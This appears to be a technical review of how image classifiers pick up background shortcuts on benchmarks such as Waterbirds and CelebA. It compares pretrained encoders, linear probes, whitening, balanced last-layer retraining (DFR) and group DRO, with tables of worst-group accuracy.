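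A feature with a large spread needs only a small weight to have a large effect. If one feature has five times the spread of another, it can have the same effect on the scores with a fifth of the weight, so it adds 1/25 as much to the squared size of the weights. A head that must keep its weights small will therefore rely more on the background than on the bird if the background varies more. The usual penalty on large weights has the same result.

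Holstege and colleagues counteract this with whitening, which makes the embedding dimensions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of linear heads on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without using background labels. But they had already fine-tuned the encoder on Waterbirds, so the gain may differ for a frozen encoder. On a text benchmark, whitening made no significant difference, perhaps because the spurious feature did not have high variance.

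### The case against relying on pretraining

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training Is Right for You* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry argue that pretraining helps a classifier handle unfamiliar inputs but does not protect it from biased training data. They distinguish two kinds of change between training and use. In an in-support shift, every new image could plausibly have appeared in training, and the shift changes only how often each kind of image appears. For example, most cats might be indoors and most dogs outdoors in the training photographs, with the pattern reversed in use. In an out-of-support shift, some images are of a kind absent from training, such as night photographs for a classifier trained on daytime ones.

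Their theoretical argument concerns logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier. Pretraining enters only through the starting weights. They assume that the training inputs have no component in some directions, and that the loss has a minimum. They then prove that gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

final weights = weights fixed by the training data + the part of the starting weights in directions absent from the training data.

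Suppose three numbers describe each photograph of a cow or camel: the animal's shape, the ground, and darkness, which is zero in daylight. If all the training photographs show daylight, the weight on darkness never changes during training. The weights on shape and ground reach the same final values wherever they start, provided that shape and ground vary independently enough to determine them. Pretraining that sets the starting weights can therefore change the classifier's answer for a cow at night, but not for a cow on sand in daylight.

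The assumption that the loss has a minimum fails when a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly, because larger weights then keep lowering the loss. The direction of the weights still tends towards the max-margin classifier, which also depends only on the training data. But it converges slowly, so the starting weights can still affect the classifier after long training.

#### Four artificial shifts

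Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on real networks using a measure called effective robustness. Among networks trained from scratch, accuracy on ordinary test images usually predicts accuracy on shifted images well. A network's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted images minus this predicted accuracy, in percentage points. A pretrained network may therefore be more accurate than networks trained from scratch on both sets of images and still have an effective robustness of zero.

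They made four altered versions of ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Shifted test images | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes are common and 500 are rare | The common and rare classes trade places | In-support |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support |
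| Flip | Normal | Upside down | Out-of-support |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fully fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. One was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, and the other was AugReg. In some runs, they trained the head alone first. The fine-tuned networks had substantial effective robustness to the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none to the spurious tint and the label shift.

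The result for the spurious tint held at several correlation strengths. The one exception was when 90% of the training images had their class's tint, where the pretrained networks showed some effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were so rare in this case that they were almost a new kind of input, and that pretraining helped the networks generalise from the few examples. This exception matters for Waterbirds, where the correlation is even stronger and the smallest group has only 56 training images.

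#### Natural shifts

The same pattern appeared with less artificial images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained ones. They tested them on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles ImageNet, and on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. On ImageNet-V2, no pretrained network had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet Sketch, some pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness.

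They then trained a classifier to tell each shifted test set from ordinary ImageNet images, and used its output to estimate how likely each test image was under ImageNet relative to the shifted set. They split each test set by this ratio, counting images below 0.2 as out-of-support. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pretraining increased effective robustness much more on the out-of-support images than on the rest. This remained true when they reweighted the images to make the two parts equally difficult.

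On ImageNet-V2, pretraining helped little with either part. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that its images are harder than ImageNet's but not really unfamiliar. The natural shifts are weaker evidence about bias than the tint experiment, because only 162 of the 50,889 sketches counted as in-support and an image can look like an ImageNet photograph without having a misleading background.

#### Combining pretraining with less biased data

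If pretraining and bias correction solve different problems, combining them should help more than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by training on satellite images from 2002–2012 and measuring accuracy on images from 2016–2017, in the region where the classifier did worst. Pretraining and balanced retraining each gave some effective robustness. Combining them gave more, and the two methods corrected mostly different images.

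A second test used small photographs that combined both problems, with a spurious tint in training and an unfamiliar black border at test time. Combining pretraining with randomly tinted training images gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The images corrected by the two methods overlapped more than in the first test, probably because every test image had both problems.

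One experiment classified hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave very little effective robustness. The researchers then built a set of 64 images from 32 photographs of women, pairing each with a copy in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to non-blond or the reverse. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so that age, face and hairstyle could not predict the label.

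CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images had high average accuracy and was more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA, which has more than 160,000 training images. Networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data generalised less well to men and needed many more examples to reach similar accuracy. Fine-tuning on 64 unedited photographs of women, half with blond hair and half without, also gave a robust classifier, though editing worked better.

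### Reconciling this with the gains on Waterbirds

Larger pretraining datasets can substantially raise worst-group accuracy. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned vision transformers on Waterbirds. A network pretrained on 1.3 million images had a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, while one with the same design pretrained on 12.8 million images reached 89.3%. Their developers also altered the images differently during pretraining, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap.

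In a background-swap test, the share of consistent answers rose from 71.9% to 93.9%. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the improvement to better generalisation from the training images that contradict the shortcut. They also found high error rates when such images were scarce, which is consistent with the exception in the tint experiment.

It also fits the worked calculation. Raising d from 1.5 to 2.5 increases accuracy on waterbirds on land from 55% to 95%, while average accuracy rises from 98.2% to 99.8%. If networks trained from scratch follow the same curve, pretraining that only increases d has an effective robustness of zero, even though accuracy on the minority group rises by 40 points. Balancing the groups moves the classifier off this curve. At d = 2, it lowers average accuracy from 99.3% to 97.7% and raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 83% to 97.7%.

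This suggests that pretraining should help most when the new dataset is too small for a network to learn to recognise the object. Kirichenko and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with ones trained from scratch. On the 4,795 images of Waterbirds, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 74.9% and average accuracy from 88.0% to 98.1%. On the much larger CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 39.8% to 46.9% and hardly changed average accuracy.

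*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) also found that ImageNet pretraining helped an ordinary classifier on CelebA but left it with lower effective robustness than a generative classifier trained from scratch. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for a new image.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues are therefore right that pretraining doesn't remove the incentive to use a spurious feature, but pretraining can still improve accuracy on minority groups.

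### From fine-tuned networks to frozen encoders

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, so their experiments don't directly test linear probes. They note that networks with only a newly trained head are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, although usually less accurate on familiar data. In their tint experiment, CLIP kept substantial effective robustness when fine-tuning used a very low learning rate or few passes through the data, but its accuracy was lower. Training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network did not help with the in-support shifts.

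Their theorem applies to a linear probe if the embeddings are treated as the inputs. It then implies that the head's starting weights don't matter for familiar kinds of images, so a head that begins by ignoring the background will learn to use it if it helps predict the training labels. But the theorem can't be used to compare two encoders, because changing the encoder changes the inputs. It doesn't establish how much a larger d would help.

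Freezing does have an advantage for unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that, when the pretrained embeddings are good, full fine-tuning does worse than a linear probe in directions absent from the training data. Waterbirds on land are rare in the training set but not absent, so the proof doesn't guarantee a gain on them. A frozen encoder also can't learn to distinguish the birds any better, so its d may be smaller than a fine-tuned encoder's.

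A developer can estimate how much of the error comes from the biased training images and how much from the encoder. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) does this for three pretrained encoders by fitting linear heads on part of the Waterbirds test set, where backgrounds are balanced, and testing them on the rest. If these heads do much better than a linear probe trained on the biased training images, the embedding already contains the information needed to recognise the birds, and the training images are the main problem. If they also do badly, a different encoder may help more than a better-balanced training set.

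## Choosing an encoder and training a classifier on its embeddings

Trying a different encoder costs little, because a frozen encoder needs to process each image only once. The developer can then fit as many heads as needed to the stored embeddings. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one or more pretrained encoders.
2. Run every image through each encoder and store the embeddings.
3. Fit a linear head to the training embeddings, with a penalty on large weights.
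4. Repeat step 3 with different penalties, and keep the head that does best on the validation images.
5. Report the accuracy on each group of test images, with the number of images in the group.

### Storing embeddings and fitting the head

A mid-sized version of DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels or captions, turns each image into 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the embeddings of the 11,788 images in Waterbirds take up about 36 megabytes. *CanViT* (2026) uses DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and writes all the embeddings to disk before training any heads. A stored embedding can't change between passes through the data, so a developer who wants random crops or flips must store embeddings of several versions of each image.

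Holstege and colleagues give a complete recipe for steps 3 and 4. Their head minimises

average of (class weight × logistic loss) + (τ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct class, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The class weights give the two classes equal total weight, which on Waterbirds means 2.15 for each waterbird and 0.65 for each landbird. In the worked calculation, this weighting lowered the error on waterbirds on land, but at d = 2 it also raised the error on landbirds on water from 6% to 10%.

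They try 24 values of τ, from 0.00001 to 5 million. The software library scikit-learn uses a different setting, C, which equals 1/(nτ) for n training images. Its default, C = 1, corresponds to a τ of about 0.0002 on Waterbirds, which is a weak penalty.

Standardising the embeddings lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, whereas whitening did not lower it. Standardising gives each dimension the same variance but leaves the dimensions correlated. Holstege and colleagues compute the whitening transform from the training embeddings alone and apply it unchanged to the validation and test embeddings. They also adjust the estimated variances, because whitening can greatly magnify noise in directions where the embeddings hardly vary, but the adjustment made no significant difference on these benchmarks.

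For step 4, the developer must choose how to measure which penalty is best. Using worst-group accuracy requires background labels for the validation images. Holstege and colleagues instead use the average of the two class accuracies, which requires only class labels. Even with background labels, worst-group accuracy would be a noisy guide in their case, because their validation set has the same strong correlation between class and background as the training set and contains only 13 waterbirds on land.

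### A frozen encoder as the whole remedy

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues proposed that a linear probe on a large enough encoder might fix the problem by itself (*You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*, 2022). They tested 18 network designs on Waterbirds: five ResNets, eight RegNetYs (another family of convolutional networks) and five vision transformers (ViTs). In a name such as ViT-H/14, the letter after the hyphen is the model's size (base, large or huge) and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

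The encoders had public weights, and none was trained on Waterbirds. Some were pretrained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs, others were pretrained to predict the hashtags on Instagram photographs (SWAG), and the rest were pretrained with SWAG and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

Mehta and colleagues fitted each head by standard training for 20 passes through the data. They tried all nine combinations of three learning rates and three weight penalties, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy. They ran every experiment with three random seeds. The method therefore uses background labels for tuning, though not for training.

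The table shows average worst-group accuracy in per cent for the designs with SWAG weights:

| Encoder | ImageNet only | SWAG only | SWAG, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7 | 78.9 | 87.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 82.1 | 90.1 |
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RegNetY 128GF | – | 84.4 | 87.4 |

With the encoder design held fixed, switching from ImageNet to SWAG pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 16 points. The best probe reached 90.1%, slightly above the 89.2% that the paper lists for group DRO, though the group DRO figure comes from a fine-tuned ResNet-50, a much smaller network. The best probe's overall accuracy was 95.2%, about 5 points higher than its worst-group accuracy.

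The gains came from using better encoders, not from freezing alone. A frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 69.7%, less than the 72.6% the paper lists for the same architecture fine-tuned on Waterbirds with standard training.

Larger networks helped consistently only when the pretraining data were also large. Among the ImageNet-pretrained ResNets, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.2% with 18 layers to 69.7% with 50, then fell to 67.1% with 152. The ImageNet-pretrained RegNetYs also showed no steady trend. With SWAG pretraining, which uses a larger dataset, every increase in size helped.

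Patch size mattered more than network size among the ImageNet ViTs. ViT-B/32 scored 57.8%, compared with 65.3% for ViT-B/16, and the gap was similar for the large models. Going from base to large added less than 2 points. Smaller patches may preserve details such as the shape of a bill, which matter when the bird fills only part of the picture.

Mehta and colleagues also conclude that large ViTs do better than large convolutional networks. Their results support this only for encoders fine-tuned on ImageNet. With SWAG alone, the largest RegNetY scored 84.4% and the largest ViT 82.1%.

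### What the ImageNet step adds

Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy by 2 to 3 points for four of the six SWAG encoders and by 8 points for ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. One likely reason is that ImageNet's classes include dozens of kinds of bird, such as pelicans, albatrosses and jays, so fine-tuning trains the encoder on a task very close to telling waterbirds from landbirds. In the worked calculation, this step would increase d.

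The encoders pretrained only on ImageNet had the same bird labels and none scored above 70%, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. The labels seem to help most when they are used to further train a large encoder that has already learned from billions of images.

The type of label may matter as well. Hashtags can describe the place or the occasion, so encoding the setting helps a model predict them, whereas ImageNet labels name an object. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that a SWAG encoder had a much smaller background gap after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

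Repeating the last step without ImageNet's bird classes would help separate these explanations, but Mehta and colleagues did not try it. Until someone does, the 90.1% is weak evidence about tasks whose classes are missing from the pretraining labels, such as recognising disease in X-rays.

### Lower accuracy with CLIP and SigLIP 2

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, obtained much lower figures from newer encoders. They tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a Google encoder that also learned from images and their captions, on Waterbirds at the usual 95% correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

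| Encoder | Linear probe | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 57.1 | 73.9 | 65.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 67.3 |

LP-FT fits the head first and then fine-tunes the whole network. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

Network size accounts for a large part of the gap between the CLIP and SigLIP 2 scores and Mehta and colleagues' best result. Their ViT-B/16 scored 77.8% with SWAG and ImageNet pretraining, 12 points below their ViT-H/14. CLIP scored about 16 points lower than this ViT-B/16, and SigLIP 2 about 10 points lower. Both scores are closer to the 65.3% of the ViT-B/16 pretrained only on ImageNet.

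Pretraining is one possible reason for the rest. CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned from captions, which, like hashtags, often mention the setting, and neither model was fine-tuned on ImageNet's bird classes.

Tuning is another difference. Zaazou and Thomas trained every probe for 30 passes with the same learning rate, whereas Mehta and colleagues chose the best of nine combinations of settings by worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues showed that such settings can matter a lot when fine-tuning networks. A third difference, class weighting, probably doesn't explain the lower scores, because Zaazou and Thomas gave the two classes equal weight, which should help waterbirds on land.

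Image resolution may also be a factor. Zaazou and Thomas shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, but Mehta and colleagues don't report the size they used. Neither team tested the other's encoders, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### Supervised, image-text or self-supervised pretraining

A fairer comparison fits the same kind of head to different encoders. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, did this with four encoders:

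- a ResNet-50 that they had first fine-tuned on the biased training images
- CLIP ViT-B/32, pretrained on images and captions
- DINOv2 ViT-B/14, pretrained on images alone (self-supervised)
- a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet labels (supervised).

On Waterbirds, the plain probe on DINOv2 reached 84% worst-group accuracy. The other three scored below 63%, and the ResNet-50 only 51%. DINOv2 did far better than CLIP, even though DINOv2 was pretrained without any text or class labels.

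Some of its lead over CLIP may come from its smaller patches, which were less than half as wide as CLIP's. The scores may also be too low overall, because Octadion and colleagues standardised the embeddings and left C at 1, and both choices may increase a head's reliance on the background.

The lead did not hold for hair colour in CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was only 20.3% for the DINOv2 probe and 26.3% for the supervised ViT. An encoder that works well for birds on unusual backgrounds can fail badly on another task.

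The worked calculation suggests that worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA than on Waterbirds mainly because the embedding separates hair colours less clearly than birds. CelebA's training set contains 66,874 men with other hair colours and 1,387 blond men, so the penalty for a blond man is ln(66,874/1,387) = 3.9, about the same as the 4.1 for a waterbird on land. If blond men are the worst group, an accuracy of 20.3% implies a d of about 1.0 for hair colour, while 84% on Waterbirds implies a d of about 2.0 for birds.

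With balanced groups, a d of 1.0 would give an accuracy of about 85% in every group. A head that Octadion and colleagues trained with group DRO on the same CelebA embeddings reached 84.6%. The close match is probably partly luck, because on Waterbirds the same calculation predicts 98%, while balanced retraining reached 94.9%. Still, on both datasets the DINOv2 embeddings contained much more class information than the plain probe used.

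A linear classifier could identify the background from DINOv2's embeddings with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for CLIP. DINOv2's result on Waterbirds therefore isn't due to its embeddings leaving out the background.

Zaazou and Thomas found that encoders differ in how they combine object and background information. They embedded 300,000 composite scenes and compared each embedding with the sum of the embeddings of the object alone and the background alone. Among the base-size encoders, the average cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.72 to 0.75 for supervised encoders and 0.66 for DINOv2. A high value means that object and background contribute almost separately to the embedding, but a developer can't infer from it which contribution a head will use. SigLIP 2 has a higher value than CLIP, yet its plain probe did better on Waterbirds.

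#### DINOv3

*DINOv3* (2025) reports linear probes trained on ImageNet and tested on several altered or unusual versions of it. The table compares the accuracy of its largest model, which has seven billion parameters, with that of the largest DINOv2:

| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and sculptures) | 81.1% | 91.1% |
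| ImageNet Sketch | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions and places) | 66.4% | 79.0% |

DINOv3 improved far more on unusual images than on ordinary ones. It roughly matched the best image-text encoders on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, and outperformed SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet.

ObjectNet is the closest of these tests to measuring background shortcuts, but it changes the viewpoint and the object's orientation along with the setting. None of the tests trains the head on photographs in which one background is paired with one class, so they don't measure protection against biased training data. The results make DINOv3 a good candidate for step 1, but a developer would still need to measure its accuracy by group.

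### Frozen or fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can damage a good encoder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* traces the damage to the start of training, when the new head is still random. The first steps change the embeddings of the training images to suit this random head, while the embeddings of unfamiliar images change less. The final head then fits the altered embeddings but not those of unfamiliar images. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data.

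The paper's remedy is LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which trains the head on frozen embeddings before fine-tuning the whole network. Because the head already fits the embeddings, fine-tuning tends to change them less. LP-FT was on average 1 percentage point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on data from the training distribution and 10 points more accurate on data from outside it.

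Pretraining on a large dataset does not prevent fine-tuning from reducing robustness. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks that could already classify ImageNet on one of eight ImageNet variants, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on the other seven. Fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy on the other variants. When the new dataset was small, networks pretrained on two billion captioned images could end up less robust than networks with much less pretraining. A linear probe worked best for the networks pretrained on two billion images. However, Hwang and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network, and a lower one might have done less harm.

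These results concern unfamiliar kinds of images, but on Waterbirds, fine-tuning did better than freezing. In Zaazou and Thomas's experiments, LP-FT raised worst-group accuracy over the linear probe by 3 points for SigLIP 2 and by 11 and 17 points for the two CLIP encoders. Average accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/16 also rose, from 79.8% to 88.8%, which suggests that its encoder became better at telling the birds apart. WiSE-FT, which moves the network halfway back to its original weights, lost much or all of this gain.

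Ghosal and colleagues also provide evidence that a fine-tuned encoder can do well on this benchmark. They compared ViTs of 6 to 86 million parameters with convolutional networks of 24 to 211 million, and found the ViTs more robust when the pretraining dataset was large enough. Their fine-tuned ViT with the larger pretraining dataset came within one percentage point of the worst-group accuracy of Mehta and colleagues' frozen ViT-H/14, which was pretrained on hundreds of times as many images.

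Fine-tuning on biased photographs can also make the embedding depend more on the background. Zaazou and Thomas measured how far the average embedding of a kind of bird moves when the background changes, relative to the spread of the embeddings. After LP-FT on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images, this index rose from 30.4 to 38.5 for CLIP and from 36.8 to 45.1 for SigLIP 2. Fine-tuning is therefore safer when the training set contains at least some birds on the unexpected background, because otherwise nothing in the training labels discourages the encoder from relying even more on the background.

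## Retraining the classifier on a balanced set of images

A head learns to use the background because the background predicts the class in the training images. The most direct remedy is to refit the head on images where the background doesn't predict the class, as with the balanced groups in the worked calculation. The best-known version is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022.

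### The procedure

DFR needs an encoder and a set of images with both class and background labels. Kirichenko and colleagues usually fine-tuned the encoder on the biased training images first. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Store the embeddings of the labelled images.
2. Keep every image in the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the other groups.
3. Discard the old head and fit a new one to this balanced subset by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty.
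4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

The two smallest of the four groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has 532 images. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, which gives a head many ways to fit 532 images perfectly. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so the head uses fewer of the embedding's numbers. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds instead of 92.9%, and 86.0% on CelebA instead of 88.3%.

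Averaging the heads lets the final head use more of the majority images than any one subset contains. Because the heads are linear, averaging their weights gives the same scores as averaging their outputs. On CelebA, a single head reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads on half of the validation images, chose the strength that did best on the other half, and then refitted the head on both halves.

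### What the encoder had already learned

On Waterbirds, balanced retraining raised the worst-group accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The worked calculation predicts this kind of tradeoff.

A new linear head can't add information to the embeddings, so they must already have contained good information about the birds. The earlier test supports this, since replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on birds on grey.

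Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the full images and 93.1% on the backgrounds alone. The network relied on whichever feature correlated with the label, even when that feature was the bird.

The same thing happened with stronger correlations. In one coloured-digit task, each class had its own colour in 99.5% of training images. A small network trained from scratch had 0% accuracy on its worst group, and fitting a new head to balanced data raised this to 80.4%. In the digit-and-photograph task from Shah and colleagues, a head fitted to balanced data could classify the photograph almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone, as long as the digit matched the label in no more than 99% of the original training images.

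Kirichenko and colleagues tested retraining on real photographs, using *ImageNet-9*. They froze the encoder of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a head to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-9 training images. This head correctly classified 92% of objects shown alone, but only 86% of objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Fitting the head to training images with random backgrounds improved both scores. An equal mixture of ordinary and random-background images also kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs.

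They then changed the background of each test image in seven ways, using random scenes, paintings and plain colours. The classifier's answer stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the first head and 92.4% with the head fitted to random backgrounds, so retraining the head prevented only about two-fifths of the changed answers. Retraining the head also has limits when the unwanted cue is texture. Fitting a head to images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

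### Which images to use

The source of the balanced images makes a large difference. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for several combinations of encoder and head:

| Encoder | Images used for the head | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | All training images | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Balanced training images | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| Fine-tuned without the minority groups | Balanced training images | 89.9 | 89.0 |
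| Fine-tuned | Balanced validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Frozen after ImageNet pretraining | Balanced validation images | 88.7 | 73.1 |

On CelebA, retraining the head on a balanced set of images worked much better when the encoder had not been trained on the set's images of blond men, a minority group in the dataset. An encoder can memorise the minority images it is trained on, and their embeddings then differ from those of new minority images. A head fitted to the embeddings of memorised images is therefore less accurate on new ones.

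A frozen pretrained encoder avoids this problem if its pretraining data included neither the training images nor the validation images. A developer can then probably train the head on either set. However, the frozen encoder may be weaker than a fine-tuned one. The frozen ResNet-50 scored about 4 points lower than the fine-tuned one on Waterbirds and 15 points lower on CelebA.

Discarding majority images also worked better than showing the minority images more often. When retraining the heads on training images, repeated sampling reached 76.5% on Waterbirds and 56.1% on CelebA, compared with 90.2% and 80.7% for balanced subsets. This fits the argument that copying points doesn't change the max-margin classifier. But the repeated-sampling heads lacked the L1 penalty and the averaging, so some of the gap may not come from discarding images.

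Retraining more than the head didn't help. On the balanced Waterbirds validation images, retraining the last two layers gave 93.1%, the same as retraining only the head. Retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%, because a few hundred images are too few to train an encoder.

Balanced retraining also reduces the effect of poor training settings. One network fine-tuned with a strong penalty on large weights scored 24.1% on its worst group, but 88.0% with a new head. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes retraining only the last layer as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness.

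### Group DRO mostly improves the head

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is meant to prevent the shortcut while the whole network trains, by minimising the largest of the groups' average losses.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network on the weighted loss. If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in 100 steps.

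A classifier can easily memorise small groups, which makes their training loss misleadingly low. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a setting to tune. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

Group DRO requires a background label for every training image, and its results depend heavily on the settings. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, while *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 78.6%, taken from an earlier benchmark comparison.

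Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO produces a better encoder or only a better head. They trained ResNet-50 networks in different ways, recorded their worst-group accuracy, and then gave each a new head fitted to balanced validation images:

| Training method | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, balanced head | CelebA, original head | CelebA, balanced head |
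|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69% | 91% | 44% | 89% |
| Group DRO, full length | 68% | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

The networks differed by up to 47 points with their original heads, but by at most 3 with balanced heads. A new head did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their original heads were already close to the best possible. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better in the head.

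Waterbirds is a weak test of this conclusion because a frozen encoder with a balanced head already reaches about 88%, which leaves little room for a better encoder to improve the result. CelebA is a stronger test because fine-tuning matters much more there. Even so, group DRO's encoder was only about 2 points better than the one from standard training.

The procedure helped less with chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the shortcut was the chest drain. The researchers calculated AUC separately for patients with and without a drain, and the lower of the two values rose only from about 0.69 to 0.72. The labelled images included no healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers could not balance all four groups.

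### Seventy-eight networks

If the head can be corrected easily, the quality of the encoder matters more. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks with different designs and pretraining on Waterbirds, then retrained each network's head on balanced data. Average accuracy before retraining predicted worst-group accuracy afterwards almost perfectly. Each extra point of average accuracy went with about 3.9 more points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and about 4.6 more across another 78 networks on CelebA.

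Worst-group accuracy before retraining was a poorer guide to performance after retraining than average accuracy was. Many of the Waterbirds networks scored about 20% on their worst group regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy before retraining but lower average accuracy than a large ConvNeXt. A developer who plans to retrain the head on balanced images can therefore compare fine-tuned encoders by average accuracy, which requires no background labels.

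Vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks. A fine-tuned ConvNeXt Large reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with standard training alone, close to the 89.3% that Ghosal and colleagues reported for a transformer.

For most networks, fine-tuning on Waterbirds added little once the head was trained on balanced images. ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, reached 94% frozen and 94.3% after fine-tuning. A frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2%, while Mehta and colleagues' plain linear probe on the same architecture scored 69.7%. Most of that improvement seems to come from how the head was trained, although the two teams used different settings.

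The best result, 97.2%, came from a ConvNeXt Large that was also trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet before it was fine-tuned on Waterbirds, so the difference between 94% and 97.2% doesn't measure the benefit of fine-tuning on Waterbirds. The larger ImageNet also includes many of the bird types in Waterbirds, which is one reason Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of an encoder. On CelebA, the best frozen encoder reached 88.3% and the best fine-tuned one 92.2%.

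They also compared kinds of pretraining with the design fixed. Each ResNet-50 below was fine-tuned on the benchmark and then given a balanced head:

| Starting point | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 56% | 86% |
| ImageNet labels | 94% | 88% |
| DINO (no labels) | 89% | 89% |
| SimCLR (no labels) | 85% | 89% |
| Barlow Twins (no labels) | 88% | 87% |

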